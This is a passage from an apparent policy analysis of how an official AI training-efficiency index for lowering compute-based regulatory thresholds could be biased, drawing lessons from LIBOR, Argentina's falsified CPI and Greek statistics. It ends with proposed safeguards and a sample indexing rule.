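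Banks had two reasons to lie. Their derivatives traders made or lost money depending on each day's rate, and traders at Barclays and elsewhere asked the colleagues who submitted the bank's figures to raise or lower those figures. During the financial crisis, banks also understated their borrowing costs, because the association published each submission with the bank's name and a high one made the bank look financially weak. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay American and British authorities about $450 million. UBS agreed to pay about $1.5 billion that December.

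Proving that an estimate is false can be difficult even with the traders' messages as evidence, because several rates may be honest estimates of what a bank could pay, and a trader can ask for the most convenient one. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader who had spent more than five years in prison for rigging LIBOR. The trial judge had told the jury that a submission influenced by a bank's trading interests could not be a genuine estimate. The Supreme Court held that the jury should have decided whether the submissions were genuine, though it thought there was ample evidence on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted him.

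### From estimates to recorded transactions

In July 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's market regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. They make one administrator responsible for the whole process, even if other firms collect the data or do the arithmetic. The administrator has to:

- manage conflicts of interest and set up a separate body to oversee the benchmark;
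- publish the method, and consult users before a major change to it;
- explain how far each result depended on judgement;
- hold the firms that submit data to a code of conduct;
- keep records for five years and arrange audits;
- plan for the day when the benchmark ends.

IOSCO's principles on data addressed LIBOR's main problem. IOSCO wanted benchmarks anchored in real transactions between independent parties in an active market. It allowed estimates but asked administrators to state which kinds of data they use and in what order of preference. LIBOR could not meet that standard for long, because banks had largely stopped making each other unsecured loans that lasted for months, and on many days the panel had few transactions to go on. A new administrator took over in 2014 and tightened the process, but it could not fix the shortage of transactions. The dollar panel made its last submissions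 in June 2023.

The main American replacement for LIBOR is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates it from overnight loans secured by US government debt, which total more than $1 trillion a day. It ranks the loans by interest rate and takes the rate at the midpoint of the total volume. Banks don't submit estimates, so a bank that wanted to move SOFR would have to lend or borrow huge sums at unfavorable rates.

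Switching to SOFR had a drawback, because it measures something different from LIBOR. An overnight loan backed by government bonds is much safer than an unsecured three-month loan to a bank, so its rate is normally lower. Contracts that switched from three-month dollar LIBOR typically added a fixed 0.26 percentage points, the median gap between the two rates over the previous five years. Many older contracts had no workable rule for what to do when LIBOR ended, so Congress passed a law in 2022 to supply one.

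### Three separate weaknesses

A published number can be unreliable because of who runs the office that produces it, who supplies the data, or who can recompute the result. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others.

| Custodian | Who holds the office | Who supplies the inputs | Who can recompute the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | A commissioner the president can dismiss | Employers and state insurance records | Mostly its own staff, since firms' answers are confidential |
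| *Doing Business* | Managers under the Bank's leaders | Local experts | The Bank's own team, who had altered the data |
| LIBOR | The banks' trade association | The same banks | Anybody, from the published submissions |

LIBOR was the easiest of the three to recompute. Anyone with the day's submissions could repeat the trimmed mean in a minute and get the official rate, but the rate was still false. Publishing the submissions also gave banks a reason to lie, so from 2013 the administrator withheld each bank's figure for three months. Outsiders can't rebuild the BLS's job estimates from firms' answers, and a president removed its commissioner on a whim, but the employers who answer its survey gain nothing from a wrong national total. At the World Bank, the local experts' answers were mostly sound, and the falsification happened between their questionnaires and the published table.

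Of the three, the established agency has the best record, since nobody has shown that it published a false figure, even when its head was under attack. It owes that record partly to its procedures and partly to data suppliers who have no stake in the result. An AI efficiency index could copy the procedures, but if it relied on AI developers for its data, its suppliers would have a stake in the result, as LIBOR's did, whichever body calculated it. For the same reason, Greece's statistics office, ELSTAT, needed access to the accounts behind the totals as well as independence.

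## How could an AI efficiency index be bent without inventing a number?

Whoever runs an AI efficiency index could report that efficiency doubles every year, or that it rises fiftyfold, and defend either figure with published research. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, surveyed the estimates in February 2026 and found error bars ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

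Dividing a threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the index would lower it after three years to 1.25 × 10^25 at a twofold annual rate, 10^23 at tenfold and 8 × 10^20 at fiftyfold. The first figure is close to the EU's present threshold, and a single A100 chip running at full speed could reach the last in about a month. The highest of the three is more than 15,000 times the lowest, although nobody has falsified anything. By comparison, Argentina falsified its inflation rate for years, and its official price level ended up wrong by a factor of about two.

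### Lines through the cheapest models

The simplest method is to fix a level of ability, such as a certain score on a set of tests, and find the least training compute that has been enough to reach it. Researchers list every model that reached the level with less compute than any before it, plot compute against release date and fit a line. If the least compute needed was 10^25 FLOP last year and is 10^24 this year, efficiency has risen tenfold.

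Release dates are public, and outsiders can test any model they can use. But only the developer knows a model's training compute, unless it publishes the figure or enough detail for others to estimate it.

Aaron Scher applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Using compute estimates from Epoch AI and test scores from Artificial Analysis, Scher found a different rate of progress at each level of ability. The average, with subjective weights, was about 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. Both summaries use the same data, but after three years they would put the threshold at levels that differ by a factor of 53. Scher's overall estimate, which also took account of earlier research, was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

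Each line rests on a handful of models, so a single odd one can tilt it. Ho notes in the survey for Epoch AI that one of Scher's ability levels implied a gain of 30,000-fold a year. Ho also notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. More likely, OpenAI already had better methods than xAI, and the line shows a difference between two companies as progress over time.

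### Statistical models of many systems

A statistical model can draw on far more data, but it needs assumptions about how the data fit together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from 1,324 scores that 179 AI models had achieved on 38 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Many of the models had taken different tests, so the researchers first placed them all on one scale of ability:

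**expected score = S(slope × (model's ability − benchmark's difficulty))**

S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the recorded scores. The next step relates ability to compute:

**ability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k is how much ability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k). The study's central values were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives about a sixfold fall in compute a year.

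To estimate k, the researchers needed families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. They had enough data for only three such families, each with four models and all from Meta's Llama series. The estimated rate was fourfold a year for Llama 2 and twentyfold for Llama 3.1, and the researchers could not explain the difference. After three years, a custodian who used the Llama 2 rate would set the threshold 125 times higher than one who used the Llama 3.1 rate.

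An earlier statistical study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and others, 2024), covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the figure as 8.4 months, or a 2.7-fold reduction a year, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. After three years, the threshold would differ by a factor of 45 depending on which end of that interval was used.

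The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate far too high or too low. Ho accepts that some developers plainly have better methods than others, and calls the objection potentially devastating because the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

### Retraining old designs

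A custodian could measure efficiency without the developers' figures by training an old design and a new one on the same data and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same accuracy. This requires only published designs and a lot of compute.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with the older LSTM design it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one, so the gain from this one invention grows with the amount of compute. When the researchers extended the trend to the compute budgets of 2023, the switch to an early version of the Transformer accounted for a factor of 352. All the innovations they considered came to a factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year.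 The 2024 study's total for the same period was 22,000.

The researchers' largest test model had 29 million parameters. Their experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, so they had to extrapolate the trend to draw conclusions up to 10^23. Over that range, a small change in the slope greatly changes the result. Tadepalli quotes a total of 6,930 from the same paper, presumably from an earlier version, so an honest revision seems to have halved the result.

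Running the comparison at the scale that matters for the law would be very expensive. To find out what an old design can do with 10^26 FLOP, somebody would have to train an obsolete model with that much compute, which would take 10,000 A100 chips roughly a year.

### How far apart the estimates are

The most recent attempt to combine the estimates is Tadepalli's, from October 2026. Tadepalli wanted to know whether AI research could speed itself up without more computing power, and needed a rate of efficiency growth to find out. The study pools four estimates:

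- the fall in the price of running models of a fixed ability, adjusted for cheaper hardware (3.2-fold a year);
- the 2024 study of language models (2.7-fold);
- a similar study of image recognition (2.5-fold);
- the part of the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments that does not depend on scale (1.1-fold).

Tadepalli gives the price estimate half the weight and divides the rest equally. The result is 2.5-fold a year, with a range from about 1.5 to 7.5. Equal weights would have given 2.2-fold.

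| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | 10^26 FLOP threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Retraining | 2.1-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Statistical model | 2.7-fold | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model | 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | Judgement | 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^23 |
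| MIRI, median | Lines through the cheapest models | 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Lines through the cheapest models | 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The first three rates are similar but measure different things. The 2024 study covers only the initial stage of training, while half of Tadepalli's figure reflects the cost of running a trained model. A sceptical essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, makes the same complaint about the 2024 study, the price study that Tadepalli uses and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Its author, who admits to having no experience of training language models, thinks that improvements to the core algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer, total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

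A custodian who wanted to favour somebody could do so without using the extreme values in the table. Suppose efficiency truly triples every year and the custodian reports Tadepalli's pooled estimate, a factor of 2.5. After five years the threshold should be 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP, but the legal threshold would be 1.0 × 10^24, about 2.5 times the correct value. An auditor who checked any single year would find a plausible number from a respectable source.

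### Which tests, and at what level of ability

Different developers' models have different strengths, so the choice of benchmarks affects whose models look efficient. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. The problem was larger when outside researchers compared AI models with people. Most people solve abstract puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single scale can reproduce both rankings, so *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four scales.

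A custodian can also change the weights without adding or removing a question. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence in the statistical model. This can shift models' ratings, and small shifts have large effects on measured efficiency. With their value of k, raising a model's rating by 0.1 makes its training look 1.8 times as efficient. That increase is smaller than the gap on their scale between OpenAI's o3, rated 2.51, and GPT-5, rated 2.65.

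The level of ability chosen affects the index as much as the tests do. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison gave 7.9 or 29 depending on the level of accuracy, and Scher's rates varied far more. The natural choice for a legal index is the ability that a model trained at the threshold had in the base year. But once most new models score close to 100% on a test, it can't distinguish between them, and the custodian has to replace it with a harder one on which the old models may score close to zero.

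### Whether cheaper data and borrowed ability count

The amateur model nanochat matches GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, a fall of about 600-fold in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough guess at the causes: cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better algorithms for 5, software that makes fuller use of the chips for 2.5, and better training data for 8.

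| What the index counts | Gain in seven years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms only | 5-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Algorithms and data | 40-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Total cost | 600-fold | 2.5-fold |

An index used for a threshold in FLOP should count both algorithms and data, since both reduce the number of operations a developer needs. Data are hard to measure, though. Retraining experiments usually compare how well models predict text, and that score depends on which text the researchers use. Developers also pay specialists to write training material that nobody else can see. Epoch AI's survey suggests that better data may explain most of the measured progress, so an index that left data out could miss most of it.

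Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes it harder to decide what compute to count. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's ability and needed 3% of the compute. Efficiency rises 33-fold if the custodian counts only DistilBERT's training, but adding the compute that went into BERT brings the total to 103% of the original, so nothing has been saved.

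Ho and colleagues left distilled models out because they wanted to know what a given amount of compute achieves on its own. Scher counted them because a developer who can learn from an existing model needs less compute to catch up. Counting them suits a law meant to cover everyone able to build a dangerous model, but it also raises the index and so lowers the threshold for developers who train from scratch without that saving. The custodian may not know which models to exclude, since developers don't always disclose distillation. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from its larger GPT-4.5.

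### Training after the main run

Developers now do a good deal of training after the main run, for instance by rewarding a model when it solves a problem. California's threshold includes this later compute, but the published efficiency estimates mostly exclude it because developers rarely disclose it.

Suppose that two years ago a given level of ability took 10 units of compute, all in the main training run. Today it takes 5, with 2 in the main run and 3 in later training, so efficiency has doubled. A custodian who counts only the main run but tests the finished model will report a fivefold gain, and the threshold will be 2.5 times too low. A custodian who tests models before the later training will miss whatever that training added. Either omission could be large, since Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, brought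 a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. These models also cost more to run, which an index of training efficiency doesn't measure.

### The scale of the comparison

The indexing formula divides the threshold by one number, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that efficiency has risen more for models trained with more compute. They estimate that it has risen by a factor of thousands since 2012 at the compute budgets of 2023, but perhaps only 20-fold for models trained with about 10^16 FLOP. If they are right, a custodian who can afford to test only small models will understate the index that applies at 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold will be too high.

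The choice of which old design to compare against can matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains larger and larger Transformers for years without any new ideas. All of them use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each input. These models appear to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. But they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so that comparison shows no growth. After three years, the comparison with an LSTM would have lowered a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to 2.3 × 10^25, while the comparison with an ordinary Transformer would have left it unchanged.

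Both calculations are correct, and an auditor could reproduce either. A custodian can also overstate progress by multiplying gains measured in separate experiments. Multiplying the gains from the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but combining the improvements in one model produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

### When to change the method

Even a custodian who has no choice about the new method may be able to choose when to adopt it. Suppose the index has tripled in each of its first two years and stands at 9. New research then shows that efficiency has been quadrupling all along. By the end of the third year, the custodian could justify any of these thresholds:

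| Decision | Index | Threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the new method and correct the past | 64 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Adopt it for the third year only | 36 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Wait another year | 27 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

Correcting past figures gives the most accurate index, but it also brings under the law models that were exempt when their developers trained them. A cautious official might therefore delay the correction, and so might a minister who wants to spare a local company. Argentina's government gave respectable reasons for postponing its new CPI in 2026.

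### A revision in the open

On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates its Capabilities Index, which grew out of work by Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Publications* page dates the change and credits it to Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry. The index rates the ability of AI models, so it is only one ingredient of an efficiency estimate. The new version is Bayesian, meaning that it calculates a range of probable values for each model's ability. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

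Thirteen days later an outsider, Tim H (2026), reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on how the calculation treats perfect scores. The likely reason is that the S-shaped curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a perfect score would imply infinite ability and the software has to replace it with a slightly lower one. With a slope of 1, a score of 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are only about one unit apart on the scale of the 2025 paper. The effect on a model's final rating is much smaller, because the rating combines many benchmarks, but few officials would think of the choice of replacement score as a policy decision.

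Nobody outside INDEC could have run such a test on Argentina's falsified CPI, because INDEC kept its changes of method secret. Epoch AI made its revision openly, which let a reader find the weakness in it within two weeks.

Epoch AI's index also changes in more routine ways. The 2025 paper used 38 benchmarks, while Epoch AI now lists 41 and periodically updates the test results behind the index. Epoch AI set the scale using two models, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and one version of GPT-5 150. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI said it planned to let users select their own benchmarks and see the scores under various "rebasings".

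None of this matters much while nobody's legal duties depend on the index, but people already bet on it. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores if Epoch AI revises the method. If the meaning of the scores changes, the person who settles the bets may make whatever adjustment seems appropriate. That works for a small wager, but a company facing a fine of up to $1 million would want to know in advance who makes the adjustment and how.

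### What the developers can withhold

Whichever method the custodian chooses, the companies that the threshold regulates hold most of the useful evidence about leading models. In the discussion of the index's launch, Epoch AI acknowledged that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. It also tests small models less often than leading ones. Both gaps make an efficiency index harder to build, because it depends on data about recent models that achieved a lot with little compute.

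A developer can influence the index without making a false statement, by not disclosing how much compute its most efficient model used. The line through the most efficient models can't include one whose compute is unknown, so the omission holds the index down. This keeps the threshold high, which helps the company if its other models are close to the threshold. If a company instead understated a model's compute to keep it below the threshold, the model would look more efficient than it was, which would raise the index and lower the threshold for everyone.

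Developers can influence scores too. Whatever the law says, they have commercial reasons to train their models towards well-known benchmarks, because high scores attract customers. If the models improve on the tests but not in ordinary use, the index overstates efficiency and the threshold becomes too low. Epoch AI's survey treats this as a reason to be only slightly more sceptical about fast progress, since models that do well on benchmarks also improve at other things. A company that wants a low index could decline to have an efficient model tested.

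Developers also pay for some of the research. Google DeepMind funded the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, and two of its five authors worked there. The code is public, the paper openly discusses its weak points, and nothing suggests that the funding affected the result. But an official index would need stronger assurance of independence than that, particularly after LIBOR, where the banks that supplied the figures had a stake in the outcome.

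A developer can know much more than the public, as Anthropic does. It has adapted Epoch AI's method for its own use with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to an independent set of notes titled *Epoch AI*, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. It has also sorted its research work into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it published only the overall shares, so Tadepalli could not use the data.

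Giving an outside evaluator access does not fully solve the problem. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

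That reason is plausible, and it would apply even more strongly to an efficiency index, because a detailed account of how a company cut its training compute by two thirds would help its competitors. METR had at least seen the evidence, so its estimate is worth more than a company's own statement. But readers cannot repeat the calculation, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

### Why a shadow index would be harder to build

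Alberto Cavallo could check Argentina's inflation rate because supermarkets publish their prices to attract customers. He could also collect many prices every day and test his method in countries with honest statistics.

An outsider checking an AI efficiency index would have none of these advantages. Developers have no commercial need to reveal their training compute. Only a few models a year set a new record for efficiency at any level of ability. No other country has a trusted official index against which to test the method.

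Even if the existing estimates agreed, their agreement would be weak evidence because they are not independent. Scher's study and much of the other research relied on Epoch AI's compute figures, so a mistake in that database could appear in several results at once. Tadepalli's average includes both the 2024 study and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Argentina's online and provincial price indices did not share a source in this way.

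The larger difficulty is that estimates of AI efficiency have wide error bars. Argentina's shadow indices agreed closely enough to make the official error obvious. If the custodian of an efficiency index reported a twofold gain when the true gain was fivefold, the reported figure would still fall within Anson Ho's 80% range, so critics could argue for another estimate but could not show that the official one was false.

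Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its size and the amount of training data when the developer releases the weights and describes the training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scored substantially higher on a common test of knowledge. Epoch AI derives an efficiency gain of twofold to fivefold a year from that comparison. But at those rates, an index that started at 1 could be anywhere from 8 to 125 after three years.

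The closest equivalent to Cavallo's supermarket prices is what companies charge for using their models. These prices are public, so researchers can track the cost of reaching a given test score. Tadepalli gives the most weight to an estimate made this way, in which efficiency rose 3.2-fold a year for models with public weights, after allowing for cheaper hardware (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). But the prices reflect the cost of running a model, while the threshold concerns the cost of training one, and a developer can make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it. If an official index stood still for years while prices kept falling, there would be good reason to investigate, but nobody could work out from the prices whether the custodian should have reported 2.5 or 3.

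## Which safeguards carry over, and how should the rule be written?

Six safeguards recur in the cases, and each of them failed somewhere.

| Safeguard | Case that supports it | What it did not prevent | Form for an efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected tenure | Argentina's government removed the CPI's senior statisticians in 2007 and then falsified the index | Fifteen years of legal proceedings against Greece's chief statistician | Fixed term, dismissal only on grounds listed in law, legal costs paid |
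| Fixed release calendar | World Bank leaders held back a finished ranking in 2017 while staff looked for ways to raise China | The missing US price data for October 2025 | One release date a year, set in law |
| Methods published before results | INDEC never disclosed its changes of method after 2007 | The Argentine government's postponement of a published method in 2026 | Tests and formulas published a year before they count |
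| Outside access to source data | Eurostat could not find Greece's unpaid hospital bills in summary tables | Anthropic's redaction of most of the evidence METR found most informative | Inspectors who can read developers' training records |
| Shadow indices | Independent price indices exposed Argentina's false inflation rate | Official use of that rate until 2015 | A rival estimate named in law, with a review if the two diverge |
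| Penalties for false inputs | Banks with a stake in LIBOR submitted false estimates | A ten-month delay before Austria told Eurostat of a problem with Salzburg's debt | Fines for false or missing figures that exceed the gain from them |

The entries in the last column are inferences from the cases. Two international standards support most of the safeguards, though neither was written with AI in mind.

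### The UN principles and the European code

The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) contains ten principles, which the Statistical Commission first adopted in 1994. Under these principles, statistical agencies should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds and publish information about their sources and methods. They may comment when others misuse their figures. They must keep data on individual people and companies confidential and use the data only for statistics.

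According to the resolution, these values also need the backing of laws and institutions. INDEC falsified Argentina's CPI thirteen years after the Statistical Commission adopted the principles, so adopting them is not enough to prevent falsification. The commission has since approved an advisory board to help countries apply the principles (UN Statistics Division, *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*), but a government that wants a false number can ignore the board's advice.

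The European Statistics Code of Practice is more specific. Its current edition dates from November 2017, according to Statistics Austria's *European Statistics Code of Practice*, and Eurostat's *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025) still refers readers to it. *Ensuring the Professional Independence of European Statistics* (O'Hanlon, 2026) sets out the code's eight tests of independence. They give the head of the statistical office sole responsibility for methods and releases, a rule that Greece's chief statistician invoked in court. They also require the office to publish its figures separately from political statements. The law must list the grounds for dismissing the head, and these cannot include reasons that compromise professional independence. UN guidance reproduced in CARICOM's *UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* has the same requirement on dismissal.

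O'Hanlon, a former head of Ireland's statistics office, also describes how the EU turned parts of the code into binding law. A 2009 regulation protected independence "without prejudice to" national institutional and budgetary arrangements, which left governments a large exception. In 2015 the EU removed the exception and barred the heads of national statistics offices from taking instructions from any government.

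The protection is weaker for bodies that produce official statistics but are not the national statistics office. O'Hanlon notes that managers who are not statisticians may make the statistical decisions in those bodies. The Greek accounting office behind many of the false deficit figures was in this position, and an AI regulator that compiled its own efficiency index would be too. The law should therefore designate the index's custodian as a statistical authority and keep it separate from the regulator.

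The UN's confidentiality principle is another reason to separate the custodian from the regulator. Developers will be more candid about their training compute if the custodian cannot pass the figures to an enforcement team. But the custodian would also have to stay silent if it learned that a developer had crossed the threshold without reporting it, so the regulator would need its own reports and inspections to catch that developer.

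### What the standards leave out

Neither standard would have covered the legal costs of Andreas Georgiou, the former head of Greek statistics. O'Hanlon recounts that Georgiou depended on international fundraising and free legal help, and that Eurostat and the IMF did not challenge the Greek authorities vigorously in public. O'Hanlon proposes that the state fully indemnify chief statisticians and senior colleagues when they defend their professional decisions. The custodian of an efficiency index would need this at least as much, because the companies that become subject to the law through its figures can afford long lawsuits. The indemnity should not cover deliberate falsification, which the safeguards are meant to prevent.

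O'Hanlon also wants governance bodies at national and EU level with the staff and authority to open investigations and publish reports. The EU body could investigate events in any member state. Such a body could have asked early on why Greek prosecutors were pursuing a statistician over figures that Eurostat had accepted. It would also partly address the worry that an independent custodian is accountable to nobody.

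A release calendar depends on money as well as law. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had a published calendar in October 2025 and still missed a month, because Congress had not funded it. The UN Statistics Division, in its guidelines for policymakers, asks governments for sufficient and stable resources. For an efficiency index, that probably means paying for several years of work in advance.

Eurostat plans major revisions to its methods well ahead, warns users of considerable changes and tells them the likely effect where it can. It typically updates the weights of an index every five years. The tests in an AI index become outdated much sooner, so its custodian will have to change methods often, and each change could be used to favour somebody.

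### When the method changes

The judgment of England's Court of Appeal on Argentina's GDP-linked securities describes several ways to write an adjustment clause. In 2004 the economists Borensztein and Mauro proposed basing payments on GDP as estimated on a set date and ignoring later revisions. (Borensztein later testified for Argentina.) The same year, the White House Council of Economic Advisers suggested that governments continue the old series alongside any new one until the last contract expires. Britain's inflation-linked bonds similarly still follow the Retail Price Index, although the government now prefers another measure.

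The judges found that continuing Argentina's old GDP series would not be unduly difficult or expensive. But an efficiency index cannot keep its original method for the life of the law, because no amount of money can keep a worn-out test useful.

Chain-linking, which British and American statisticians use for GDP, is a better fit. They measure each year's growth separately, using the same method at the start and end of the year, and multiply the results. If the old tests show a threefold gain in one year and the new tests show a fourfold gain in the next, the index rises twelvefold over the two years. The custodian never compares a score on an old test with a score on a new one.

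Chain-linking leaves open when a new method takes effect, and Argentina's rebasing showed how much can depend on that date. A fixed delay removes most of the custodian's discretion over it. If a new method counts only from the first full year after publication, the custodian cannot adopt it early to get a result that suits somebody. The custodian could still finish the work late on purpose, so the law should also set dates for reviewing the method.

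### A limit, and a second opinion

In their advice to California's working group, Arnold and Bernardo name three obstacles to updating a threshold: companies fear surprises, legislators fear that an agency will extend the law too far, and agencies may lack expertise. Their remedies include fixed review dates, a clause that states the law's purpose, and bounds on how far an update can go. One such bound is a yearly limit. For example, if the threshold could fall by at most a factor of five in a year, a single strange result could not suddenly bring hundreds of small developers under the law.

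This limit protects companies from an index that is too high, but it doesn't protect the public from one that is too low, because a custodian can report no progress at all without coming near it. Comparison with a shadow index has to cover that case. It should use the total change since the base date, because a small bias is invisible in any one year but compounds over time.

But honest estimates also diverge in this way. A difference of 26% a year reaches a factor of two in three years. Two published research estimates, 2.1-fold and 2.7-fold a year, would differ by more than that after three years. A gap should therefore start an investigation, but the shadow index should not automatically replace the official one. Otherwise whoever compiled the shadow index would control the threshold, and companies would lobby them instead.

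Somebody must also have the power to correct the official number. For an efficiency index, this should be a panel that neither the custodian nor the minister appoints. O'Hanlon's proposed governance bodies could choose its members. The US government's terms for inflation-linked savings bonds are a poor model because they let the debtor judge whether a change to the index has seriously harmed its creditors. If legislation or an executive order alters the CPI in a way that does so, the US Treasury must choose a substitute index after consulting the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but the Treasury Secretary decides whether this has happened, and the decision is final. Argentina's securities were slightly better, since the economy ministry's calculations bound investors except in cases of bad faith, wilful misconduct or manifest error.

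### When the number does not appear

The rule must not freeze the threshold when the index is missing if the people who can withhold the index gain from the freeze. A minister could withhold an efficiency index by cutting the custodian's budget, the custodian by missing the deadline, and developers by refusing to supply data. A minister who wants to attract investment and a developer just above next year's lower threshold both want the current threshold to stay. The error also compounds. If efficiency triples each year, a frozen threshold is nine times too high after two missed releases.

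The US government faced this problem in 2025, and two of its agencies handled it differently. To calculate November's index without October's prices, the Bureau of Labor Statistics carried September's prices forward, as if they had not changed. Its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* acknowledges that this can understate inflation when prices are rising. The effect on rents lasted until April 2026, because the bureau surveys each group of homes only every six months.

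The bureau had a good reason to carry prices forward, because this was the last resort in its published method and the bureau feared that people would see an improvised alternative as manipulation. This is an argument for writing a better fallback in advance.

The Treasury already had one. It owed payments on inflation-linked bonds, whose terms assume that prices keep rising at their recent pace:

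**missing month = previous month × (1 + last 12-month inflation)^(1/12)**

This gave an index number of 325.604 for October, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities*. NISA Investment Advisors' *TIPS Fallback Plan for First ever Missed CPI Report* (2025) calculates the implied rise for the month as 0.25%. The Treasury also announced it would keep the 325.604 figure even if the bureau later published a real one.

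ISDA, the derivatives trade association, recommended that its members also use the Treasury's formula in private contracts, because different substitutes for the same month threatened to disrupt the market, Mondo Visione reported. If the EU, California and New York all tied thresholds to one efficiency index, they would be wise to agree on the same fallback.

When an efficiency index isn't published, the rule can follow the Treasury's approach and repeat the last published yearly gain. No fallback is neutral in every year. If progress has just sped up, somebody who wants a high threshold still gains a little by withholding the index, and if it has slowed, a regulator who wants a low threshold gains. Both advantages are much smaller than the one a freeze gives to somebody who wants a high threshold. The rule should also let the next real figure correct the threshold, so that nobody keeps the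 advantage for long.

### A sample rule

The sample rule starts at 10^26 FLOP and updates the threshold once a year:

**target = 10^26 ÷ index**

The threshold moves to the target if that changes it by a factor of five or less. Otherwise, it moves toward the target by a factor of five. The figures in the table are examples, and other numbers would be as easy to defend.

| Clause | Terms | Origin |
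|---|---|---|
| Yearly update | The threshold falls as the index rises | Heim and Koessler describe this adjustment; the formula is an inference |
| Method changes | Chain-linked gains; a new method counts from the first full year after publication; the custodian also recalculates past years with it | Inference from the GDP-linked securities |
| Limit | At most a factor of five a year, up or down | Arnold and Bernardo propose bounds; the factor is an inference |
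| Comparison | If the official index and either the shadow index or the recalculated series differ by more than a factor of two, the panel reports before the next update and may correct the index | Inference from Argentina's CPI |
| Missing index | Repeat the last yearly gain; after a second missing year, the panel sets the index | US Treasury for the formula; the rest is an inference |

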